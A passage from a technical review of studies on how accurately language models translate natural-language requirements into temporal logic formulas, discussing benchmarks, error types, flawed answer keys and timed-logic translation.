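In one of the paper's two examples, the output "will be set to" one of four computations in a certain navigation mode. GPT-4o wrote an invariant of the form G(mode → output set), but the reference answer is a response property, G(mode → F output set), because the system may need time to choose. The model's formula is too strong by that standard, but an engineer could defend it. The Bosch voltage requirement involved the same choice between "now" and "eventually".

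In the other example, a spacecraft that computes its angles from two navigation modules must use a weighted average of them "unless" it switches to a single module or the GPS signal returns. With *dual* for the two-module mode, *average* for the weighted average, and *exit* for either of the two exceptions, the formulas are:

- GPT-4o: G((dual ∧ ¬exit) → average)
- Reference: G(dual → (average U exit))

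Ma and colleagues count the first formula as wrong because it treats "unless" as a plain negation and not as "until". But the reference has a problem of its own. Since U is the strong until, it requires an exit to happen eventually. Consider the trace

{dual, average}

repeated forever. The spacecraft stays in the two-module mode and always uses the right average. Nothing in the English forbids this, yet the reference rejects it and GPT-4o's formula accepts it.

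Replacing U with the weak until W would fix the reference formula. The fixed version differs from GPT-4o's formula only if *dual* ends without an exit, when it still requires the average and GPT-4o's does not. The two are equivalent if the craft can leave the two-module mode only by switching to one module or regaining GPS. GPT-4o's supposed mistake may therefore be a better translation than the answer key, and the 43.8% partly measures agreement with the key's conventions.

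Ma and colleagues' own method, Req2LTL, first has the language model break the sentence into a tree. The model looks for the scope, such as "always" or an operating mode, then splits the rest at words like "and", "if" and "until", stopping at atomic propositions. A conventional program checks the tree and converts it into LTL with fixed rules. If the sentence names no scope, the method adds a G automatically, which removes one chance of omitting it.

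| Method | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain instruction | 43.8% | 34.8% |
| NL2LTL | 55.4% | 54.0% |
| nl2spec | 56.3% | 54.5% |
| NL2TL | 65.2% | 58.0% |
| Req2LTL | 88.4% | 86.6% |

Removing either part of the method lowered GPT-4o's score, to 65.2% without the tree and to 58.9% with the tree but in a single step. Some of the improvement may come from learning the answer key's conventions, since Req2LTL's instructions include examples of typical industrial phrasing and the plain instruction does not. The 13 requirements that the full method still got wrong were mostly vague. One called for an action "as soon as possible", which the model translated as "eventually" and the experts as "in the next state". Engineers corrected all 13 within ten minutes by editing a diagram of the tree.

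The paper sorts errors by cause, not by kind of requirement. With the plain instruction, most errors came from misread timing or lost nesting. Ma and colleagues excluded requirements with numerical time bounds. They also excluded requirements with no temporal constraint, which removed some of the easiest material from the sample. A simple condition on a sensor reading, which would become a one-operator invariant, could easily have been excluded for this reason.

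### Correcting one piece at a time

The idea of splitting the sentence is older than Req2LTL. In 2023, Cosler and colleagues introduced nl2spec, an interactive tool in which a model lists "sub-translations", each pairing a phrase of the sentence with a piece of the formula. The user can correct any wrong pair, and the model then produces a new formula from the corrected list.

An example input for the tool starts with "Globally" and says that two grants do not hold at the same time "until it is allowed". At least two formulas fit:

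1. ¬(grant₀ ∧ grant₁) U allowed
2. G(¬(grant₀ ∧ grant₁) U allowed)

Under formula 1, the ban ends permanently once *allowed* has been true. Under formula 2, the ban applies whenever *allowed* is false, and *allowed* must be true infinitely often. The trace {allowed}; {grant₀, grant₁} satisfies only formula 1. A user is more likely to notice the choice when shown "globally" and "until it is allowed" matched to separate operators than when shown only the finished formula.

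The user must still be able to read small pieces of LTL. Benchmarks usually test nl2spec without the user, which removes its main feature, so its scores in those tests, including the 56.3% above, measure how well its prompt works.

### Declare, where the kinds have names

Business software uses the language Declare for rules about the order of activities, such as "payment comes only after approval". Declare has about twenty named templates, each with a fixed formula for finite traces. For example, response has the usual formula G(x → F y), and precedence has (¬y) W x, with the weak until written out in full. Declare also gives separate names to different readings of an ambiguous English rule. "Alternate response" requires a reaction before the next trigger, and "chain response" requires one in the next state. Declare's version of the logic allows exactly one activity per state, so there is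 no need to decide whether an approval and a payment may coincide.

Fionda, Ielo and Ricca, in *Are Large Language Models Fluent in Declarative Process Mining?*, tested ten models on round-trip translation. They generated 180 specifications, each with 5 to 20 random constraints over 3 to 10 activities. A model described each specification in English and then translated its description back into Declare. A solver checked whether the result was equivalent to the original.

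GPT-4o did best and most consistently, and smaller models such as Mistral-Nemo and Llama 3.2 did much worse. Equivalence was a demanding test because one wrong constraint can make the whole specification fail. A model that got each constraint right 97% of the time, independently of the others, would get all 5 constraints of a short specification right 86% of the time and all 20 of a long one only 54% of the time.

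When a result was not equivalent, it was more often too strong than too weak. Fionda and colleagues conclude that models tend to add too many restrictions, but contradictory constraints could also explain some of the cases. No trace satisfies constraints that contradict each other, so they count as stricter than any other specification. Contradictions become more likely as the number of constraints grows, and the paper describes inconsistencies in Mistral-Nemo's output.

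The round trip also differs from formalizing an engineer's sentence because the prompt gave the models wording for the templates. For example, it explained that "response" means that every time one activity occurs, the other must occur in the future as well. A model that uses this wording only has to recognize its own phrase when translating back. The study reports results by model, number of constraints and number of activities, but not by template, so it does not show whether models confuse precedence with response.

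### Where the near-perfect scores come from

Accuracies on other benchmarks are around 95% or higher. Req2LTL, for example, scored between 94.5% and 96.7% on three academic sets about circuits, navigation and office email. These sets are easier for reasons largely unrelated to the kind of requirement they contain.

These benchmarks contain few distinct formulas. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) counts them in several widely used datasets. One dataset of robot commands has 11,109 sentences but only 37 distinct formulas, and another has 3,371 sentences and also 37 formulas. A model trained on part of such a dataset has probably already seen every formula in the test set, paired with different sentences.

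Many tests also replace the propositions with placeholders. "You have an apple until you eat it" becomes "prop1 until prop2", and the model only has to write prop1 U prop2. Nearly every word other than the placeholders then corresponds to an operator.

English and colleagues built the benchmark VLTL-Bench to measure what happens without this help. It has about 22,000 sentences set in a warehouse, at traffic lights and in a rescue operation. A model has to find the phrases that stand for propositions, translate the sentence, and match each phrase to the right condition in a list. The last step can be awkward when the sentence and the system use different names for the same thing. In one example, "long chair" means the item the system calls a bench, and "glass for alcoholic beverage" means a wine glass.

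A small trained model from the NL2TL system correctly translated 100% of the sentences when they contained placeholders. When the researchers combined the best available method for each step, accuracy fell to 54.4% for the rescue operation, 60.1% for the traffic lights and 46.2% for the warehouse.

Even these lower figures are probably too high. The best matching method identified all the propositions in only 13% of the warehouse sentences, and a formula with a wrong proposition is hardly ever equivalent to the right one. The figures are also almost identical to the results of a separate test in the paper, which checks each formula on just one trace it should accept and one it should reject. The "end-to-end" scores seem to come from this more lenient test.

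All of the sentences in VLTL-Bench come from only 43 templates, 36 of which English and colleagues took from the test set for nl2spec. A perfect score with placeholders therefore means that the trained model learned to recognize 43 templates. Some templates also produce strange sentences. In one warehouse example, at least one of dropping off a chair, waiting and looking for a glass "holds" at every moment.

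*LTLGUARD* (Andresel, Mateis and colleagues, 2026) uses the same 36 nl2spec sentences as one of its tests, so papers may agree partly because they share test sentences. Its other test set contains 70 sentences, mostly safety and response requirements, with several paraphrases for the same formula. Without any aids, the best of the four small models tested, Qwen2.5-14B, wrote valid LTL for 95.7% of the sentences but a correct formula for only 68.5%. Adding LTL's grammar to the prompt, which was meant to help, cut the share of correct formulas to 34.2%.

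Andresel and colleagues accept that no reference answer can settle the meaning of a sentence like "every request is followed by a grant", because it leaves open how soon the grant must come. Paraphrases don't resolve this, since a test set can include ten wordings of a response rule while only one reading is marked correct.

In Ma and colleagues' study, GPT-4o identified the propositions but failed at the structure, while the models in English and colleagues' study did the opposite. The difference probably comes from the test sentences. Aerospace requirements name their variables but nest several conditions, whereas VLTL-Bench puts unusual synonyms in simple sentence structures. Both problems appear in the 15 requirements that Newcomb and Ochoa chose.

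### Choosing a pattern instead of writing a formula

If most requirements fit a known pattern, a translator could select the pattern and fill in the propositions instead of writing a formula from scratch. In an early attempt described in *Translating Requirements in Property Specification Patterns using LLMs*, Guidotti, Pandolfo and colleagues asked Mistral 7B to rewrite 1,000 automotive requirements in the restricted English of the patterns. Only 464 of the results passed a syntax check. The check did not cover meaning, so the share of faithful translations could have been even lower.

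Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, avoid invalid output by not generating text at all. Their translator for robots uses a classifier, a model that picks from a fixed list of answers. For the instruction "visit street 5 while never entering parking lot 2", it answers four questions:

1. Must the robot visit a place? Yes.
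2. Which one? Street 5.
3. Must it avoid a place? Yes.
4. Which one? Parking lot 2.

A fixed program then joins the two patterns into F street_5 ∧ G ¬parking_lot_2. Every output is a valid formula, but no output can contain a pattern that is missing from the list. Schön and colleagues state that the translator's accuracy therefore cannot exceed the share of intended formulas that its patterns can produce.

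The patterns could produce the reference formulas for 674 of 678 robot instructions. One of the other four instructions forbids being at a certain house while picking up a certain bottle, G ¬(house ∧ bottle). The press invariant, G ¬(open ∧ moving), has the same form. The catalogue has a pattern for never entering a place but none for two conditions that must not hold together, so it could not formalize the simplest of the four press rules.

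Its version of precedence would also be wrong for the press. The pattern "avoid until" is ¬a U b, with the strong until, whereas the catalogue by Dwyer and colleagues uses the weak one. The strong until makes sense for a robot, because "stay out of the parking lot until you reach the house" also means that it must go to the house. In a pattern translator, the person who writes the catalogue makes this choice once, and it applies to every sentence.

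For requirements with deeper nesting, Schön and colleagues built a second translator. It starts with an empty formula and determines which symbol belongs at each open position, from the outermost operator inwards. They compared both translators with two much larger models that run in data centres, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

| Test set | Classifier | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
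| 678 robot instructions | 80.0% | 91.0% | 88.5% |
| 1,992 sentences with new formula shapes | 66.3% | 74.0% | 73.3% |
| 599 commands for a mine rover | 95.4% | 97.2% | 96.2% |

These are the most recent results for general-purpose models in this group of studies, and the models in the older tests are well behind. Ma and colleagues used GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, which date from 2024, as do most of the models in the Declare study. The newest models that Newcomb and Ochoa tested came out in late 2025. GPT-4o's score of 43.8% is therefore a poor guide to how a current model would score on the same spacecraft requirements.

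Newer models still make mistakes on this task. In the middle row, the propositions are just five colours, and every translator gets the list, but the set is hard because its formulas nest operators. About a quarter of the answers from the two large models did not match the reference. On the mine rover, whose commands join up to three instances of eleven known pattern families, the same models made mistakes in only 3% or 4% of cases.

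The same contrast is clearer in the classifier's results. For the middle row, Schön and colleagues trained it only on the original 4,680 sentences, none of which had the formula shapes in the test, and it scored 44.1%. In one training run, 96% of its errors had the wrong arrangement of operators. Adding thousands of generated sentences with more varied shapes raised the score to 66.3%.

The large models might do somewhat better than the table shows. Each got one run, and GPT-6 Astra ran with low reasoning effort. In the first row, the list also lacked a needed proposition for 1.8% of the instructions because of typing errors and inconsistent names in the data.

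### How much the kind of requirement explains

None of these studies reports accuracy by kind, so only the regrouped results from Newcomb and Ochoa can be used to compare kinds, and they are weak evidence. Among the ten requirements with a clear kind, differences between the four groups (invariant, response, until and order of states) account for 28% of the variation in scores. Sorting the same requirements at random into groups of the same sizes would account for 33% on average.

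In this sample, a requirement's kind predicts its score no better than a random label does. With only ten requirements, the sample could easily miss a real effect of moderate size. But the failures that lowered the invariants' scores arose where the models had to turn a permission into a ban, and a requirement of any kind can call for that. For example, the precedence rule "The press may start only after the guard is locked" also states a ban as a permission.

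Unpublished data may already contain better evidence. Every constraint in the Declare study is labelled with its template, and every mine-rover command was built from labelled pattern families, so the researchers could count errors by template or pattern family without running a new experiment. The Declare comparison would be easier to interpret because its response and precedence templates both apply to the whole trace and both have two propositions, which removes two of the differences that complicate other samples.

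## Controlled tests of what models understand about temporal logic

A wrong translation doesn't show whether the model misread the English or misunderstood the operators. Danso and colleagues tried to separate the two by testing seven models on six smaller tasks:

1. Find the phrases in a sentence that should become atomic propositions (144 sentences).
2. Decide whether a string of symbols is a well-formed LTL formula (299 strings).
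3. Translate a sentence into future-time LTL, with G, F, X and U (447 sentences, from textbooks and from the material behind *Little Tricky Logic*).
4. Translate a sentence into past-time LTL, with operators such as S ("since") and O ("once", meaning now or earlier) (294 sentences).
5. Judge whether a trace satisfies a formula.
6. Write a trace that satisfies a formula and one that violates it.

The researchers used three styles of prompt. The Minimal prompt only names the operators. The Detailed prompt adds a grammar and definitions. The Python prompt contains a short program that defines each operator as a class and evaluates formulas on traces. The language model has to complete the line that defines the formula. The researchers tried each style with no examples, with three examples, and with a request to revise the answer once. The model checker NuSMV then tested the translations for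 equivalence and for entailment in each direction, and checked the traces.

| Model | Phrases found | Well-formedness | Future-time | Past-time | Judging traces | Writing traces |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76% | 78% | 57% | 66% | 75% | 74% |
| GPT-4o | 77% | 67% | 52% | 63% | 69% | 70% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 75% | 76% | 45% | 66% | 72% | 69% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 74% | 64% | 38% | 62% | 61% | 64% |
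| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 74% | 53% | 19% | 38% | 51% | 56% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Python) | – | – | 61% | 72% | 99% | 72% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (Python) | – | – | 60% | 69% | 68% | 66% |

The first five rows show results for the Detailed prompt. The last two models got only the Python prompt, on just four tasks. The translation columns, calculated from the paper's raw counts, show the share of formulas equivalent to the reference among those that NuSMV could compare with it.

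For two models, these figures are about twice the published ones. The paper reports around 29% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and around 23% for Gemini 1.5 Flash on future-time translation with the Detailed prompt, although it says it excludes formulas that NuSMV could not compare. The test has 447 sentences, but the paper lists 762 to 875 answers per setting for these two models and marks around half of them as not comparable. No other model has more than 436 answers. This looks more like a record-keeping problem than a weakness of the two models. It also lowers the overall average to 24.37% equivalent formulas. Without the formulas that NuSMV could not compare, the pooled share is 47%.

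### Valid formulas with the wrong meaning

Models write valid formulas more often than correct ones. In *Syntax Is Easy, Semantics Is Hard*, at least 95% of GPT-4o's future-time formulas were valid LTL, but only about half were equivalent to the reference. The gap is wider for the translator in *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), whose output was valid 93.7% of the time and equivalent 27.8% of the time. Simple automatic checks miss most of these errors. Although 86.2% of the translator's formulas were valid, satisfiable and non-trivial, at least two thirds of the formulas that passed all three checks were still wrong. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, found the same contrast across many studies, and found no study with a semantic error rate below 10% on open-ended tasks.

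Recognizing valid syntax is harder for models than producing it. With the Detailed prompt, GPT-4o accepted almost no malformed formulas but rejected about two thirds of the well-formed ones. Some models rejected X(H(X(O(wykepokyro)))) because they treated "wykepokyro" as an invalid name for a proposition. This weakness is harmless in practice because an ordinary parser can check syntax perfectly.

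Mistakes with propositions are more serious. Given "Mary will not join the team and will not play the flute", several models treated the entire sentence as one proposition, which hides two negations and an "and" from any tool that uses the formula. The Minimal prompt made this more likely.

### Past time and precedence

In Danso and colleagues' counts, the models got a higher share of past-time formulas right than future-time ones in all 14 combinations of model and prompt style. Danso and colleagues nonetheless write that the models did slightly worse on past-time formulas.

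This bears on precedence, because English states such rules by looking back. "The press starts only if the guard has been locked" becomes

G(start → O locked)

which is equivalent to (¬start) W locked. The past-time version contains no "until", so the translator can't confuse the strong one with the weak one. It has the same shape as a simple invariant: an if-then inside a G.

If looking backwards were what made precedence hard, models should have scored lower on the past-time sentences than they did. But the scores don't show that precedence is easy. The past-time sentences are rewordings made for the test and may just be simpler than the future-time ones, and the researchers don't say how many are precedence rules. Models also made mistakes specific to past time, such as nesting "since" and "in the previous state" the wrong way round.

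The Detailed prompt was also a poor test of precedence. The version printed in the paper, for future-time translation, gives exact truth conditions for every operator except "until". It wrongly says that p S q ("p since q") requires q to be true now, when q only has to have been true at some point. It also forbids past operators but lists them among the permitted symbols. A model relying on this prompt would have needed to know the operators most useful for precedence already.

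### Did Python help?

The researchers' most notable finding, in their own view, is that recasting translation as Python code completion substantially improved it. The average share of equivalent future-time formulas was 46% with Python and 32% with each of the other prompts. But these averages cover different models. Two of the strongest models got only the Python prompt, and none of the three GPT models got it for translation. Only two models tried all three styles:

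| Task | Model | Minimal | Detailed | Python |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Future-time | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 43% | 57% | 63% |
| Future-time | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49% | 45% | 47% |
| Past-time | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53% | 66% | 65% |
| Past-time | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 59% | 66% | 57% |
| Judging traces | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 56% | 75% | 65% |
| Judging traces | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 71% | 72% | 66% |
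| Writing traces | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58% | 74% | 74% |
| Writing traces | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 67% | 69% | 63% |

Python was clearly the best prompt only for Claude's future-time formulas. Even there, the six-point gain over the Detailed prompt may come largely from the correct definition of "until" in the Python program, rather than from the use of code. Danso and colleagues also suggest that the Python classes helped by stopping models from combining operators wrongly. Andresel and colleagues saw something similar without Python. Their small models tended to improve most when software restricted the output to valid LTL and the prompt contained relevant examples.

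### Knowing the operators

Gemini 2.5 Flash judged 99% of traces correctly, yet 39% of its future-time formulas were wrong. The UK students in the 2024 experiments were also better at judging traces than at writing formulas. Apparently, neither was held back by a poor understanding of the operators, although the Python prompt made the model's task easier by turning trace judgment into running a short program. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 51% on yes-or-no questions, about what guessing would give.

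Between those extremes, errors were concentrated in formulas with nested operators. Models judged formulas with a single F or G reliably but often failed on XXXX F x, which means only that x holds at some point from the fifth state on. They were also better at writing traces that satisfy a formula than traces that violate it. *Teaching Temporal Logics to Neural Networks* (2020) trained a network specifically to produce satisfying traces, and the network succeeded on 96.8% of the formulas in the paper's main test, so the difficulty isn't inherent to neural networks.

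### Too weak or too strong

Excluding the two models with doubtful records, most wrong formulas were either too weak or too strong, but not both. The paper's past-time averages imply that only 4% to 12% of the other five models' formulas failed entailment in both directions. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, wrote 13% that were only too weak, 11% that were only too strong and 4% that were both. Many formulas seemed to fail both ways in the overall averages, also mostly because of the two excluded models.

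In a follow-up, a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote formulas that were too weak more often than too strong. It translated 56 future-time sentences from the *Little Tricky Logic* set, with the propositions supplied. With no examples, 26% of the scored formulas were too weak but not also too strong, and 7% were the reverse. With three examples, the figures were 17% and 13%. Leaving out an "always" would produce this kind of imbalance, but the paper does not count how often models did so.

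The same model also translated 56 security requirements about logins, sessions and access rights, drawn from the VERIFY dataset.

| Share equivalent | Three examples | No examples | One revision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Security, propositions supplied | 37.5% | 53.1% | 59.4% |
| Security, model chooses propositions | 44.4% | 47.2% | 40.0% |
| *Little Tricky Logic*, propositions supplied | 53.9% | 46.3% | 50.9% |
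| *Little Tricky Logic*, model chooses propositions | 48.1% | 48.1% | 49.0% |

Danso and colleagues conclude that security requirements are modestly harder and that supplying the propositions matters more for them. The data barely support either claim. With propositions supplied, both sets average 50%. The security percentages also imply that only 32 to 36 of the 56 formulas were scored, so each formula is worth about three percentage points.

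They report that the dominant error in both sets was a temporal operator with the wrong scope, which here means the part of the formula that the operator governs. Take the rule that after a session expires, the user has no access before logging in again:

G(expired → (¬access W login))

If the G governs only the first proposition, the formula becomes

G expired → (¬access W login)

This formula requires something only if the session is expired in every state. It accepts the trace { }; {expired, access}, in which the user keeps access forever after the session expires. The same mistake turns the press's response rule into G stop → F halted, which is vacuously true unless someone holds the stop button down in every state. The mistake can occur wherever a G encloses an if-then, including in invariants. The paper doesn't count these errors or sort them by kind of requirement.

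### Random formulas of controlled size

Nesting kept appearing among the errors, and *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (Bayat, Ozay and colleagues, 2026) varied it systematically with random formulas. *LTLBench* (2024) had already used random formulas to test how well models reason about a described system. In the 2026 study, a program generated formulas with a chosen number of symbols and discarded any that were trivial, impossible to satisfy or duplicates. This left 897 formulas, and rewritten versions with the same meaning added another 578. Fixed rules turned each formula into stiff English, such as "always prop_1 holds", and three language models each wrote a paraphrase. This produced 5,900 pairs of sentence and formula.

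Without examples in the prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 translated 67.7% correctly, GPT-5.5 62.8%, GPT-5.4 59.0%, Mistral Medium 51.3% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 44.5%. Adding six examples to the prompt raised these scores by at most four percentage points.

Some of the models' original errors were due to faulty questions. When no model got a paraphrase right, a person checked it and rewrote it if necessary. The rewriting changed 29.3% of the paraphrases and raised the average score by around ten points. It could hardly have lowered the scores, because nobody checked the paraphrases for which at least one model had given the expected answer.

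Bayat and colleagues then used a regression to separate the effects of five measures of complexity. The first four are the number of symbols in the formula as written, the number in the shortest equivalent formula in the benchmark, the depth of nesting, and the length of the English sentence. The fifth is the size of the smallest Büchi automaton the software found for the formula. This automaton is a machine with states and transitions that accepts exactly the traces that satisfy the formula, so its size depends on how much a monitor would have to remember.

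| Measure | Effect on the odds of a correct translation | Models with a significant effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Automaton size | −56% | 4 of 5 |
| Symbols in the shortest equivalent formula | −35% | 5 of 5 |
| Nesting depth | −23% | 5 of 5 |
| Length of the English sentence | −9% | 1 of 5 |
| Symbols in the formula as written | −8% | 0 of 5 |

The middle column converts the paper's coefficients into the effect of raising one measure by a standard deviation while holding the others fixed. If a model would translate a formula correctly 68% of the time, increasing automaton size by one standard deviation lowers that to about 48%. Long sentences and roundabout formulas have little effect by comparison. The difficulty comes mainly from the complexity of the behaviour that the formula describes.

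### Size, nesting or kind

Nobody labelled these formulas by kind, and most random formulas would not fit any of the four. That is informative in itself, because accuracy fell steeply with size in a test where kind played no role. Differences in size could therefore look like differences between kinds. The press formulas show how:

| Requirement | Symbols | Nesting depth | Automaton states |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
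| Invariant: never moves while open | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Response: a stop leads to a halt | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Precedence: no start before a lock | 8 | 1 | 2 |
| The same invariant, between the beginning and end of a shift | 15 | 2 | 3 |
| Response within 20 steps | 64 | 21 | 21 |

The benchmark has no weak until operator, so the precedence requirement becomes G ¬start ∨ (¬start U locked), which has eight symbols. The deadline requirement has 64 symbols in its most compact form, with each X nested inside the one before.

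By these measures, the plain invariant should be the easiest and the deadline by far the hardest, with response and precedence close together. But the invariant with a scope should be harder than the plain response. If a benchmark found that models fail more on timed requirements, the automaton's 21 states might fully explain the result. The result would still be useful to an engineer, who has to formalize the deadline either way. It would also suggest using a logic with a built-in F[0,20], which needs no chain of X's.

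Formula size does not fully explain the scores. The benchmark by English and colleagues is built on 42 distinct formulas, the longest of which has less than half as many symbols as the longest random formula. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 69.0% on these without examples, barely better than its 67.7% on the random formulas, while GPT-5.5 rose from 62.8% on the random formulas to 73.8%. The comparison is rough with so few formulas, but the odd sentences in that benchmark may have cancelled out the advantage of shorter formulas.

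One could measure the effect of requirement kind by building formulas from labelled patterns with varying scopes and adding kind to the regression as another variable. The size measures would then control for the effect of size.

### Models and people

Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 46% to 54% of the *Little Tricky Logic* sentences wrong when it was given the propositions. That is close to the students' 47% in the original study and well above the researchers' 28%, but the students and researchers translated five sentences that Greenman and colleagues chose because they were confusing, while the model translated a random sample from a set of 306. Danso and colleagues don't report any model's score on any of those five sentences, so a direct comparison would need their raw data.

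People and models made only some of the same types of mistake. People mostly left operators out or added unnecessary ones, and rarely swapped one for another. Models sometimes swapped F and G. Writing F for G turns "never moves with the guard open" into "is at some point not moving with the guard open". Models also used "=" where the correct symbol is ↔.

With the Detailed prompt, models correctly accepted 64% of satisfying traces and correctly rejected 71% of violating ones, so they were somewhat too strict. People tended to be too lenient, most often because they read "until" as its weak form. Danso and colleagues don't break down the trace errors by operator, so we don't know whether models also read "until" this way, which would be the most useful thing to know about precedence.

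### What the artificial sentences leave out

In the random benchmark, every operator in the formula has its own words in the stiff English sentence. If a sentence contains no "always", the formula has no G. One of the six examples in the prompt is "If prop_1 holds, then from that point on prop_2 must always hold", with the answer

prop_1 → G prop_2

Most readers would take "from that point on" to apply whenever prop_1 holds, which needs another G around the whole formula. The answer key requires omitting that G, even though omitting it was people's most common mistake. A model that added the unstated "always", as a safety engineer would want, would lose points.

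Danso and colleagues may have the same problem. They give ¬(x1 ∧ x2) as the usual formula for "No more than one thread can have the lock". Without the G operator, this invariant applies only to the first state, so both threads can hold the lock from the second state onwards. If the answer key contains this formula, the correct one, G ¬(x1 ∧ x2), counts as too strong.

Faulty answer keys also affect tests in first-order logic, the logic of "all" and "some". *Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?* (2025) found wrong reference answers in 93 of 302 cases examined. For "Some musicians love music", the reference answer was a formula meaning "there is someone who, if a musician, loves music", which is true if even one person is not a musician. The model o3-mini formalized the sentence correctly.

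Random formulas also lack the context that makes real requirements hard to formalize. The spacecraft requirements that Ma and colleagues collected often left timing implicit or stated it far from the condition it applied to, which placeholder sentences never do. When Bayat and colleagues replaced the placeholders with coloured regions on a robot's map, Claude Opus 4.7's score fell to 48.4%. They then used software to build controllers from the correct translations. It produced a controller for 97.3% of the translations it supported, and every controller obeyed its formula. Their system also translates each formula back into English and asks the user to approve it before building a controller, but they have not yet measured how many wrong formulas users would catch.

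## Timed requirements: benchmarks with deadlines, durations and clock cycles

Judging by formula size, a deadline should be the hardest of the press requirements in plain LTL, but logics with a clock avoid the long chains of X's. In signal temporal logic (STL), the basic statements can be comparisons such as "speed > 45". Metric temporal logic uses the same time intervals with plain true-or-false propositions. Besides the F[a,b] of the press deadline, both have G[a,b], which requires a condition to hold throughout the interval. With times in seconds, the deadline reads

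G(stop → F[0,0.2] halted)

### What a number adds to a sentence

A translator who meets a number has to choose an interval, convert the number to the tool's units, decide which event starts the clock, and decide whether the condition must hold throughout the interval or only once. (Finer choices, such as whether the endpoint counts, come on top of these.)

"Halts within 5 seconds" needs an F, and "stays halted for 5 seconds" needs a G. The second phrase also leaves the start of the clock open. If the press must stay halted for 5 seconds after an emergency stop, the 5 seconds presumably begin when the press comes to rest, not when the hand hits the button. Allowing 0.2 seconds for it to come to rest gives

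G(stop → F[0,0.2] G[0,5] halted)

The table shows some plausible wrong outputs, with all times in seconds.

| Requirement | Wrong formula | Mistake | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Halts within 200 ms | G(stop → F[0,200] halted) | Milliseconds entered as seconds | Too weak |
| Halts within 200 ms | stop → F[0,0.2] halted | No "always" | Too weak |
| Halts within 200 ms | G[0,0.2](stop → F halted) | Interval on the wrong operator | Too weak |
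| Halts within 200 ms | G(stop → F[0.01,0.2] halted) | Clock starts one sample late | Too strong |
| Stays halted for 5 s | G(stop → F[0,5] halted) | Once instead of throughout | Too weak |
| Stays halted for 5 s | G(stop → F[5,5] halted) | Checks only the last moment | Too weak |
| Stays halted for 5 s | G(stop → G[0,5] halted) | Clock starts at the button, so the press must halt instantly | Too strong |

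Only the formula containing 200 has a number that doesn't match the sentence. In the others, the number is correct but is in the wrong place or attached to the wrong operator.

### Physical systems, measured in seconds

DeepSTL was the first neural translator for STL. It generated random formulas, turned them into English with templates, and trained a network from scratch on the pairs. NL2TL instead used a language model to write the training sentences and then fine-tuned T5, an existing model. In tests by English and colleagues, NL2TL's translator made no mistakes on untimed sentences with placeholders. On timed sentences, the original DeepSTL network now scores about 20% on its own dataset.

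*ClarifySTL* (Fang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) attributes some of the errors to incomplete or ambiguous requirements. Its system asks the user questions before translating. One component looks for missing information, such as "soon" without a number of seconds. Another looks for ambiguity. When it finds any, a language model writes several candidate formulas, translates them back into English, and asks the user about the differences.

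The researchers compared ClarifySTL with 16 other methods on DeepSTL's data and on STL-DivEn, a more varied dataset expanded from 120 handwritten examples. People with at least three years' experience with STL answered the questions.

| Method | DeepSTL: tokens matched | DeepSTL: traces agreed | STL-DivEn: tokens matched | STL-DivEn: traces agreed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ClarifySTL | 67.1% | 82.7% | 70.7% | 84.9% |
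| KGST (fine-tuned model plus GPT-4o) | 52.8% | 70.3% | 57.2% | 73.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, asking questions | 45.7% | 63.2% | 54.7% | 69.5% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, direct | 40.1% | 58.4% | 55.4% | 71.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, direct | 35.8% | 53.1% | 56.8% | 72.4% |

These percentages measure how closely formulas match a reference, not how many formulas are correct. "Tokens matched" compares the two formulas position by position. Writing 500 for 5 makes one symbol mismatch, while an extra G at the front shifts all the others and can make nearly all of them mismatch. "Traces agreed" is the share of sampled traces on which the formula and the reference give the same verdict, so a formula that accepts every trace still gets credit for each trace that the reference accepts.

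Human judges also assessed the formulas by what the original sentence lacked. On DeepSTL's data, ClarifySTL's final formula was correct for 91.5% of 87 sentences with missing times, 95.2% of 39 with missing values, and 93.7% of 103 with missing logical connections. These samples are small, so the differences amount to a few sentences. For Claude 4 Sonnet, sentences with missing times had the lowest score of the three types on DeepSTL and the highest on STL-DivEn. Missing times were therefore not consistently harder to repair than missing values or logical connections.

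General-purpose models were poor at noticing ambiguity. Claude 4 Sonnet correctly judged whether a sentence was ambiguous 54% of the time, compared with 72% for computer science students with brief training. ClarifySTL's detector reached 93%, but the same artificial process produced its training and test examples.

Asking the right question doesn't guarantee a faithful formula. In the paper's main example, if signal x₁ exceeds 0.2 between seconds 10 and 150, signal x₂ has to decrease for "the next 30 seconds". The user explains that the 30 seconds start when x₁ first exceeds 0.2, and gives 0.5 as the value for the decrease. The final formula is

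F[10,150](x₁ > 0.2) → G[0,30](x₂ < 0.5)

Nothing in this formula connects the 30 seconds to x₁. If x₁ exceeds 0.2 at second 100, the formula checks x₂ from second 0 to second 30 and ignores seconds 100 to 130. It is both too weak and too strong, even though the user had just answered the question about the start. A formula that checks x₂ whenever x₁ is high would be

G[10,150](x₁ > 0.2 → G[0,30](x₂ < 0.5))

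and limiting it to the first time takes an "until" as well. (Both formulas also read "decrease 0.5" as "be below 0.5".)

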